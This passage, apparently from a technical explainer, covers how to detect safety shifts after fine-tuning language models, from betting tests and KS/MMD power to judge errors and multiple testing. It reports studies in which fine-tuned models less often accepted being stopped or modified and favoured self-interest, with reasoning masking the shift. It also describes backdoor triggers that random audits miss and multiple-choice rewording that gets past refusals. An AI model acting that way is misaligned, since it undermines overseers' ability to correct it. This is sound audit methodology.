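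If the estimated distance is too low, a correct rejection can look like a false positive. For one of the task-tuned models, 3 of 24 runs rejected at two tolerances slightly above its estimated distance. If the true false positive rate were 5%, three or more rejections would occur about 12% of the time, so this may be chance. But the model's true distance may also have exceeded those tolerances, in which case the rejections were correct.

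A large tolerance still protects against false positives as promised, but it can keep the test from detecting shifts well above the tolerance. Richter and colleagues state that the test eventually detects any distance above ε, provided that log wealth keeps growing after the deduction, but this condition can fail. With refusal rates of 95% and 85%, D is just under 0.10 if φ can use nearly its whole range, but even the best bet makes log wealth grow by only 0.029 per prompt. At a tolerance of 0.05, the deduction exceeds this growth, so log wealth shrinks on average and the test will hardly ever reject, even though D is almost twice the tolerance.

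Even a small tolerance can hide rare harms. If fine-tuning changes fewer than 0.38% of the scores, D is below 0.0038 however toxic those answers are. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not suited to isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The distance also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, so a model that has become much less toxic can exceed the tolerance.

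Betting also works with a tolerance in ordinary units. Let c be 1 if the base model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses, and let c′ be the same for the fine-tuned model. To allow compliance to rise by up to δ, the payoff can be

S = 1 + λ(c′ − c − δ),

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 + δ). Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the true rise is δ or less, including when compliance has fallen. With δ = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, the shift from 95% to 85% refusals takes about 160 prompts to detect with the best λ. Li's monitor uses a similar margin for a product's quality scores, which run from 0 to 1. Its null hypothesis is that the average has not fallen more than 0.05 below a healthy baseline. Such a test ignores changes in the shape of the distribution, but everyone involved can understand and debate the number.

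With either kind of tolerance, wealth that stays below 20 does not show that the shift is acceptable. Showing that requires an equivalence bound, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the change is small.

### Monitoring after release

The same tools can monitor a fine-tuned model after release, when a provider might change it without notice. A simple bet is slow to detect a late change, because its wealth shrinks before the change arrives. In the refusal example, 1,000 prompts without a change would typically reduce the wealth to about a millionth of its starting value. If refusals then fell from 95% to 85%, the wealth would take nearly 600 prompts to reach 20, instead of 106. A bettor that learns to bet very little when nothing is happening loses less, but still has less wealth than it began with when the change comes.

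Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by starting a new bet with one unit of wealth at every observation and adding up the wealth of all the bets. Their method also doesn't need a second model running alongside, because it estimates the expected payoff from a stored sample of data from before any change. A sample of 30 examples was enough in their experiments, but the formal guarantee holds only as the sample becomes large.

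This guarantee limits how often false alarms occur. Unlike Ville's inequality, it does not keep the probability of ever having one below 5%. A threshold of 20 ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 observations. To ensure an average of at least 10,000, the threshold must be 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the bets. One used embeddings, and another had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about how the data might have changed. On restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, bets that adapted to the data detected shifts faster than fixed measures. The clinical notes were drafts that an AI system wrote for doctors at a hospital, with the doctors' corrections, from before and after a known model update. The proposed questions showed that doctors less often needed to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary text after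 the update. This kind of explanation would be useful in a safety audit, because the team can't work out what to fix from an alarm alone.

With a single stream, however, the answers can change because users start asking different questions, even though the model has not changed. A team that can still run the base model should send both models the same prompts to remove this ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues also note that paired streams make the betting game simpler to design.

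A changing judge can cause false alarms even with paired prompts. Li's monitor therefore runs one bet on the product's scores and another on the judge's scores for the human-rated answers. An alarm from the second bet points to the judge, because changes in the product cannot affect those answers. Li simulated a change of judge by giving the same model stricter scoring instructions. In 120 runs on one dataset, the monitor attributed the change to the judge 110 times and to the product 10 times.

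That result required 200 human-rated answers and a re-scoring after every fifth item. With 50 answers and a re-scoring after every twentieth item, the monitor wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The change distorted the product scores, which triggered the product alarm long before the test for a change in the judge had enough data.

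## How small or rare a shift can be found

Whether a test detects a shift depends on the kind of shift as well as its size, and at a fixed sample size no test has useful power against every kind. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved this for tests that compare one sample with a known distribution. Take many kinds of shift that are unrelated, in the sense that the evidence for one is uncorrelated with the evidence for the others. Let each have size K, the number of standard errors by which it moves the best test designed for that kind alone. Every test with false positive rate α then satisfies

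Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of shift.

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, a specialised two-sided test detects the kind of shift it was designed for 52% of the time, and the right-hand side is about 2.5. A single test can therefore reach 50% power against at most 12 kinds of shift, and its average power over 1,000 kinds is at most 10%. Doubling the sample raises K to 2.8 and the right-hand side to about 140, so the limit matters most for shifts that are barely detectable.

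Janssen advises statisticians to find out which shifts a test detects best before they rely on it. The KS test is most sensitive to changes around the median. The kernel determines which shifts an MMD test detects best.

### Kernel tests in many dimensions

An MMD test on embeddings has less power to detect a shift in any one dimension because it compares hundreds or thousands of them at once. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) compared two normal distributions that differ by one standard deviation in a single coordinate, then added coordinates in which the two are identical. The extra coordinates do not change the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart, but the power of the MMD test fell as the dimension grew, whatever kernel width they chose.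 Some earlier experiments had given more favourable results because they shifted every coordinate, which made the total difference grow with the dimension.

When the kernel's width is set to the median distance between data points, a common choice, the squared MMD in this example is about 1/(e(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions. It falls from 0.031 with 10 dimensions to 0.0004 with 1,000. Chance variation shrinks more slowly, so the test loses power, and 100 times as many dimensions require roughly 10 times as many answers for the same power. One reason people expected the test to keep its power is that the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the dimension.

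The dimensions of a real text embedding are correlated, so the loss is probably smaller in practice. A toxicity rating avoids the problem by reducing each answer to one number, but this helps only if fine-tuning has changed how toxic the answers are.

### When only some answers change

If fine-tuning changes only a share δ of the answers, the KS distance D is δ times what it would be if every answer had changed in the same way, as in Dima and colleagues' mixtures. Squared MMD is δ² times what it would be, as in Cai and colleagues' mixtures.

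The KS and MMD tests both need a sample that grows as 1/δ², where δ is the fraction of answers that a change affects. The KS statistic shrinks in proportion to δ and its threshold in proportion to 1/√n, while the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to δ² and its threshold in proportion to 1/n. If 250 answers per model are enough to detect a change that affects every answer, the same test needs 25,000 per model when the change affects one answer in ten, and 10 million when it affects one in 200.

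### Rare harms

When the base model almost never gives a harmful answer, simply counting harmful answers works much better than this rule. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. A test of two proportions needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to detect the rise with 80% power, as Kaplan also calculates. With that many answers, the expected counts are 16 harmful answers from the base model and 36 from the fine-tuned one.

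If nothing else has changed, D is 0.005. With 4,000 scores per model, the standard KS threshold is 0.030, six times as large as D. The threshold falls to 0.005 only at about 150,000 scores per model.

| Harmful answers, base and fine-tuned | Answers per model for 80% power, two proportions | Answers per model at which D reaches the KS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 37,000 |
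| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,100 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 24,000 | 3.7 million |

The second and last rows both describe a doubling, but the harm is ten times rarer in the last row. The test of proportions therefore needs ten times as many answers there. The KS test needs a hundred times as many, because its standard threshold doesn't account for how little counts of rare events vary by chance. As with refusal labels, using a permutation threshold on harmful-or-not labels removes the KS test's disadvantage.

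Rates this low are common in research on fine-tuning. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.07% of the time before training on insecure code and 0.68% afterwards. Kaplan also points out that Betley and colleagues' eight-question evaluation has only eight independent units.

Judge errors further increase the number of answers needed. If the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the apparent rates in the example become about 1.4% and 1.9%. The difference is almost unchanged, but detecting it takes more than 10,000 answers per model.

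### Seeing no harmful answers

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.5% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 100 answers will contain no harmful ones 61% of the time, and it takes 600 answers to reduce that chance to 5%. A team that sees no harmful answers in n tries can rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3/n. After 1,000 harmless answers, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful answers per million similar requests.

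A two-sample test cannot detect a shift from a single harmful answer. If the base model gives no harmful answers and both samples are the same size, the fine-tuned model has to give at least six for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because five give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. If 0.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers are harmful, an 80% chance of getting at least six requires about 1,600 answers from each model. A team should not wait for significance if a single answer is dangerous enough, such as working instructions for a nerve agent.

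Some behaviour appears only when the prompt contains an unusual trigger. In that case, p is the probability that a prompt contains the trigger multiplied by the probability of a harmful answer when it does. Suppose the fine-tuned model always gives a harmful answer when a certain odd phrase is present, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it. An audit with 1,000 random prompts misses the behaviour 90% of the time. An audit with 50 random prompts and 20 answers to each misses it 99.5% of the time, because repeating a prompt without the phrase can't trigger the behaviour. If the team uses a fixed list of prompts in which the phrase never occurs, p is zero and the audit can't detect the behaviour at any sample size.

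The condition that exposes a shift can also be an ordinary setting, such as the reasoning mode in Kaplan's study.

### Kaplan's measurements of small shifts

Kaplan's study comes closest to directly measuring how small a safety shift an audit can detect. It compares paired differences in rates and does not use KS or MMD, but the same noise affects those tests when they run on the same kind of answers.

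Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A language model rewrote each question in six ways, which gave 180 prompts per topic. A third set contains 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, from HarmBench, a standard collection. Every model answered every prompt twice, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the answers.

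Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 6,000 medical questions each time, varying only the share of harmful answers, from 0% to 100%. Llama 3.1 8B has no separate reasoning phase.

In the same-model tests on self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, so a better classifier would have made them only slightly more precise.

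Kaplan then calculated the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest change that the comparison would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The measured change must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it does so 80% of the time when the true change is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
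|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% and 0% harmful data | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% and 0% harmful data | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama, 0% harmful data and no fine-tuning | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

Across the comparisons Kaplan lists, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The low end of the self-interest range was no larger than the differences between servers running the same unchanged model, which reached 3 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in self-interest in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. By the same rule, detecting a 5-point drop in refusals would take roughly 170 to 760 harmful requests instead of 35.

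### A shift that reasoning hides

The next table shows how many percentage points less often the fine-tuned models gave the safe answer on self-interest than the version trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
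| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, none of the models trained on up to 75% incorrect advice differed detectably from the one trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, their outputs moved steadily further from that model's as the share of incorrect advice rose. The pattern was similar on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, where the 75% model answered 2% harmfully with reasoning and 42% without.

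The size of the hidden shift is uncertain. The 95% interval around the 30-point figure runs from 21 to 40 points, and two later runs without reasoning gave 21 and 23 points. In one of these, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the difference to 5 points. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide part of the shift, but less than reasoning did.

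These results also show why a small minimum detectable drift can be misleading. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the safe self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and the comparison could detect a change of 3 points. But reasoning also pushed the fine-tuned models towards 100%, which left little room for them to differ. The comparison without reasoning was less precise but detected the shift easily because it was much larger.

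Averaging over topics can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run on seven topics, training entirely on harmful advice lowered the overall share of safe answers by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, and the share of safe answers on those fell by 12 points. A topic that stands out among seven does so partly by chance, so a fresh sample usually gives a smaller and more trustworthy estimate.

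### Bounding a shift that was not found

When a comparison found no significant change, Kaplan reported how large a change the data still allowed. This *equivalence bound* is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the difference. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because testing equivalence takes two one-sided tests, one against a large fall and one against a large rise, each at the 5% level.

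Two results that look alike in an ordinary test can have very different bounds:

| Comparison on self-interest | Change in safe answers | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% and 0% harmful data | −1.2 points | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 points |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% and 0% harmful data | −4.7 points | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 points |

Neither change is significant. But if the team had set its tolerance at 5 points, only the first result would support calling the change acceptable, because the second is compatible with both no change and a loss of 9 points.

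Kaplan computed the bounds after seeing the data, with 5 points as the reference value, so they were not a planned pass-or-fail test. The two Qwen versions ran on different servers, and the 2.9-point bound doesn't account for differences between the servers. Adding 3 points for those differences would raise the bound to about 6, above the reference value. The bound covers only the setting with reasoning on, since the same weights were 30 points worse with it off.

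A safety team that cares only about changes for the worse needs only one of the two tests. Suppose both models comply with 5% of harmful requests and the team wants to show that compliance has not risen by more than 2 points. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,500 independent answers from each model.

A similar bound is possible for the KS distance. With n independent scores from each model, each empirical curve stays within √(ln 80/(2n)) of the true curve with a probability of at least 97.5%. The true D is therefore at most

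observed D + 2 × √(ln 80/(2n))

with at least 95% confidence. With 1,000 scores per model, the added term is 0.094. An observed D of 0.03 is far from significant, but the true gap could still be as large as 12 percentage points.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

A team can choose prompts whose answers shift more when the model changes, instead of collecting more answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* develops this idea into a method called B3IT, which uses *border inputs*. These are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer.

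If only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature and g is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. Suppose a tiny update raises g from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is practically invisible. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%. If g had been 0.5 to begin with, the model would have picked the first token practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the update. The paper proves a general version of this contrast. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes easy to detect if the top tokens are tied and almost impossible to detect if they are not.

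B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short generated prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different first tokens. Rounding and random effects in serving software create many close enough ties between the most likely first tokens, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. For each of nine open models, the search found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts. B3IT then stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new answers to each.

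Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of slightly altered models. On it, a changed model had a larger test statistic than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. At that price, the best alternative that also needed only text, an MMD test at temperature 0, succeeded 61% of the time. It reached 88% at $67 a year.

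The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the provider's change log confirmed that the service had started redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also gain power by choosing prompts. They test whether a reseller provides the model it advertises by asking simple multiple-choice questions, such as which number, letter or colour to pick, which different models tend to answer differently. With five questions and 250 requests per audit, the test detected most substitutions among 240 ordered pairs of models. It sometimes also rejected the null hypothesis when only the settings had changed.

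### Whether such prompts say anything about safety

A change in the first token a model outputs after a few random characters, or in its favourite colour, is no evidence about safety. It shows that something in the model or its serving has changed, which a team that has just fine-tuned the model already knows. Server effects disturb border inputs more than other prompts, so a same-model test is especially important for them.

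A shift is easier to detect when the prompts are harmful requests that the base model refuses about half the time. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a refusal by 0.61 on every prompt. If the base model refuses a request 50% of the time, the refusal rate falls to 38%, and a test of two proportions needs about 260 answers per model for 80% power. If it refuses 99% of the time, the rate falls only to 98.4%, and the test needs about 5,000. Kaplan similarly recommends questions on which the model doesn't start near the top or bottom of the scale.

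However, this calculation assumes that fine-tuning weakens all refusals in the same proportion. It may instead weaken refusals of ambiguous requests and leave refusals of the most dangerous ones intact, or do the reverse. Requests that a model refuses half the time are often the ambiguous ones. They can serve as an early warning, but the team still has to test the dangerous requests, which takes larger samples. It should also sample new answers after selecting the prompts, and should not report the drop on borderline prompts as an estimate of the drop in ordinary use.

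### Planning the sample for labelled answers

For answers that a judge sorts into fixed categories, Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives a formula for the sample size. Let p be the base model's probability of each category and q the fine-tuned model's. One way to measure the shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

J = Σ p × ln(p/q).

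With n answers from the base model, the number m needed from the fine-tuned model is about

m = c² n V₂ / (n J² − c² V₁).

Here c is 2.8 for 80% power at the 5% level, V₁ is the variance of ln(p/q) over the base model's answers, and V₂ is the variance of p/q over the fine-tuned model's answers.

Suppose the base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, partly helps with 7% and complies with 3%, and the team wants to detect a change to 80%, 12% and 8%. Then J is 0.039, V₁ is 0.060 and V₂ is 0.065.

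| Base answers | Fine-tuned answers needed |
|---|---|
| 300 | No number is enough |
| 320 | 15,000 |
| 400 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 490 |
| Unlimited | 340 |

With fewer than about 313 base answers, the denominator is negative. Ba explains that the reference sample is then too small, and new data cannot make up for it. This matters to teams that store one sample of base answers and reuse it. The KS test has the same limitation. With 100 stored scores, its threshold stays above 0.136 no matter how many answers the team collects from the fine-tuned model.

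The exact minimum depends on the test. The formula is for a test based on the estimated J, which is useful for measuring the size of a shift. To decide whether there is a shift, Ba recommends the likelihood-ratio test (G-test), which compares the category counts with those expected if both models were the same. For the shift in the example, the G-test needs about 230 answers from each model, whereas the formula gives about 650 for samples of equal size. Both figures assume independent answers, so a team that repeats prompts has to allow for correlation between answers to the same prompt.

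Ba also advises choosing the smallest shift that would matter in practice before collecting data, and treating a non-rejection as uninformative if the test had less than 80% power against that shift. For example, Qwen's refusals fell by 9 points after training on correct advice, which was within the noise. Even the most precise of Kaplan's listed comparisons on harmful requests could reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more, so the result gives no reason to believe that the refusal rate was unchanged.

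## What a detected difference says about safety

A rejection shows that two distributions differ. The cause may be a loss of safety, a gain in safety, or a new way of wording the same answers.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier from Meta, flagged 27.0% of Qwen3-4B's answers before fine-tuning and 8.5% after training on school mathematics. A test of two proportions on these labels gives a z of about 15, correctly rejecting the hypothesis that the two rates are equal. But a team that treated every rejection as an alarm would block the fine-tuned model, even though it had less than a third as many flagged answers as the original.

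Tests on whole answers react to much more than changes in safety. Gao and colleagues' test detected that a model had been trained on code from its continuations of Wikipedia excerpts. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a missing space at the start of each answer was enough to make the test reject. A change in length has the same effect. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries shrank from 150 characters to about 70, and a safety classifier flagged 4.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmful prompts. A rejection from a test on whole answers could not have shown which kind of change caused it.

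### Text, embeddings, grades and labels

The choice of what to compare determines which changes the test can find and which irrelevant ones it will report.

| What the test compares | What it can miss | What it reports that may not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | A small change in content among large changes in wording | Length, format, a new greeting |
| Embeddings | A wrong dose in otherwise identical advice, if the vectors hardly move | Topic, tone, language |
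| Graded score | Harms that the rubric leaves out | Differences between two perfectly safe answers, or a style that the judge dislikes |
| Label | A harmful answer that becomes more detailed | Refusals that turn into safe, helpful answers |

Fine-tuning can change one measure of safety without a detectable change in another. In another experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Its refusals of harmful English prompts fell by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 9.5. The share of English answers that their classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged as unsafe or controversial rose by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +3.8. A test on refusals would detect a shift here, but a test on harmfulness probably would not. Both results can be correct, because a model can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the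 risks, which is neither a refusal nor usable help.

Compliance and harmfulness can also move in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca for both. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall.

Another drawback of a refusal label is that a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 of the base model's own refusals to the training data, flagged Korean answers rose less, but the model also refused more harmless requests. An audit that scores refusals therefore also needs harmless prompts, and it should count refusing them as a failure.

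Graded scores catch partial changes that a yes-or-no label can miss. Kaplan added a judge with a scale from 1 to 7 to catch replies that were still acceptable but more self-serving than before. But the average grade can rise by the same amount after many small changes as after a few large ones. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the mean rises by 0.04 whether 4% of the answers move from 1 to 2 or 1% move from 1 to 5, though only the second change is likely to hurt anyone.

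After fine-tuning, a test on whole answers is more useful for exploring what changed than for raising an alarm, because the witness function can help find changes that nobody thought to score. The release decision should be based on a label or grade for the harm the team fears.

### Direction, size and prompts

After the test rejects the null hypothesis, the team needs the signed difference in the harm rate, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated prompts. For Korean, Nikkumbh and colleagues report that flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, an increase of 12.7 percentage points with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 16.7. A reader can weigh that increase against the benefits of fine-tuning, which a p-value alone would not allow.

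A comparison between groups of prompts needs its own interval, because the true rises in two languages may be equal even if only one is significant. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore estimated the difference between the Korean and English rises directly, and found it was 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.8 to 16.7. The rate of flagged answers in Thai, which was not in the training data, rose by 11.7 points, and the difference from Korean was well within the range expected from noise.

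The last part of the follow-up is a list of the prompts with the largest measured changes. It will include some prompts on which the model's behavior did not change. Suppose both models refuse each of 50 prompts half the time, and the team has 20 answers to each prompt from each model. The difference in refusal rate on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the largest drop among the 50 will average about 35 points by chance. The team should draw new answers to the prompts at the top of the list before trying to explain the changes.

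### When judge errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison of two models if the biases are the same before and after fine-tuning.

Let h be the share of the base model's answers that are really harmful, a the probability that the judge flags a harmful answer, and b the probability that it flags a harmless one. The judge then flags a share b + (a − b)h of the answers. If a and b stay the same for the fine-tuned model, whose true share is h′, the measured difference is

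(a − b)(h′ − h).

The constant b has dropped out, so the judge cannot create a shift where none exists, but it can shrink a real one. On medical answers already known to be correct or harmful, Kaplan's classifier flagged 77% of the harmful ones and none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 points would be measured as 7.7. If the judge cannot recognise some kind of harm, a equals b for that kind and the measured shift is zero. Kaplan makes an exception for such cases.

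If fine-tuning also changes the judge's error rates, to a′ and b′, the measured difference gains the extra amount

(a′ − a)h′ + (b′ − b)(1 − h′).

Harmful answers are usually rare, so 1 − h′ is close to 1, and an increase in the judge's false-alarm rate raises the flagged share by almost the same amount, which looks like a loss of safety. Suppose 2% of both models' answers are harmful and the judge flags 90% of those, but the fine-tuned model's new style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%. The flagged share then rises from 2.8% to 5.7%. With 1,000 independent answers per model, a test of two proportions will reject about 90% of the time, and with more answers it will almost always reject. These rejections are correct because the score null is false, but the fine-tuned model is as safe as the original.

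Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs of this in Korean. The share of answers to *harmless* prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning. If style caused all of that increase, and had an equal effect on answers to harmful prompts, the real rise for harmful prompts was 7.2 points instead of 12.7.

Native Korean speakers then read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which model had written them. The classifier had measured a rise of 14.1 points on that run. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, so the loss of safety was real but the classifier had overestimated it.

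One of the paper's authors also read random samples of the answers. Among the Tiny Aya answers this author marked safe, the classifier had flagged 1 of 97 from the base model and 6 of 89 from the fine-tuned model. For a second model, Granite 4.1, the counts were 5 of 67 and 23 of 66. These counts estimate b and b′ directly, but they depend on the reader. This author marked more than half of the sampled Granite answers unsafe, while a second reader marked between 12% and 19% of a subset unsafe.

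### Checking the judge with human readers

People would have to read roughly 420 harmless answers from each model to detect an increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 4% with 80% power.

Reading is more efficient where the judge's verdict has changed. In the Korean comparison, the classifier gave the two models different verdicts on 53 of the 291 prompts. The second reader went through all 53 and 172 of the other 238. The number of answers marked unsafe rose by 16 on the 53 prompts and by 1 on the 172. Scaling the 1 up to all 238 prompts gives

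(16 + 1 × 238/172) / 291 = 6.0 points.

The 172 contributed little here, but without them the readers could not have found a change to which the classifier was blind.

Replacing the judge does not reliably solve the problem. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard and three other judges with 30 human labels in each language. In Korean, Qwen3Guard agreed with 24 of the 30 labels and the others with 18 to 22. One of the others agreed with only 22 even when its instructions included the rule that the human labellers had followed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider pattern consistent with this. The 13 judges it studied could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. A company that considers any dosing advice unacceptable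 can't assume that adding this rule to the judge's instructions will be enough.

According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges often give contrasting verdicts on the same input, and how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. The team should choose its judge before seeing the results and name the judge whenever reporting them.

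### Incoherent answers

The judge's errors change most when fine-tuning damages the model's ability to write. Two of the tasks that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used have very short answers. In ARC, the model answers multiple-choice science questions with one letter, and in BoolQ it answers only "True" or "False". Some models kept this format on the safety prompts and answered a dangerous request with a single character.

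Such an answer helps nobody, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. The share of flagged answers then fluctuated widely:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ARC | After BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

For Qwen3-4B, a two-sample test would show a large loss of safety after one task and a large gain after the other, but neither result may reflect a real change in safety. Across the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, the average share of flagged answers rose with the text's perplexity under GPT-2, which suggests that the classifier was flagging a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

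Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. It also helps to give the judge a separate category for answers that make no sense or miss the point. Kaplan's classifier had no category for replies that misunderstood the question, so it assigned them to one of the substantive answers. With a separate category, the team can report a rise in meaningless answers as a product fault without adding it to the count of harmful answers.

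A one-letter answer can still be harmful. If a prompt lists four methods of poisoning someone and asks which is best, answering "C" gives real help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions systematically got around refusals. A team whose product answers multiple-choice questions should write its safety prompts in that form.

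### Benchmarks that disagree

Different sets of prompts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, even with the same judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Llama Guard then flagged a much smaller share of the model's answers than before on SORRY-Bench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, but a larger share on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of prompts chosen for their clearly harmful intent.

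In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and open models fine-tuned under controlled conditions. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. They conclude that a safety evaluation of the base model is a poor guide to the safety of the fine-tuned one. The mixed results are also a reason not to rely on any single benchmark after fine-tuning.

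The result of a single combined test can also depend on the mix of prompts the curator chose. Suppose harmful answers fall by 4 points on one type of prompt and rise by 4 on another. The pooled rate falls by 2.4 points if four-fifths of the pool is of the first type, and rises by 2.4 if four-fifths is of the second. Given enough answers, an MMD test that keeps the prompts separate would reject in both cases, but it would not show whether the improvement on one type justified the harm on the other.

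*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) describes such a trade-off in three pairs of models, each with a medical and a general version. The six models' average risk scores were all between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, with overlapping intervals. In every pair, though, the medical model showed at least one concrete kind of risk less often, such as risky dosing advice. In two of the pairs it was also more overconfident, and safer dosing advice to one patient does not make up for a confident wrong answer to another.

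An average over several fine-tuned models can also hide differences between them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, but the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

### Testing several dimensions

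It is better to test each kind of harm separately and correct for the number of tests. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* covers six risk categories and three pairs of models, which makes 18 tests. Without a correction, 18 independent tests would give at least one false positive 60% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and keeps the chance of *any* false positive at or below 5%. The medical study used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with 0.05 × k/m. It then rejects every hypothesis up to the last place at which the p-value is below its cut-off. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the rejections are false on average. Here is an invented example with six categories:

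| Place | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
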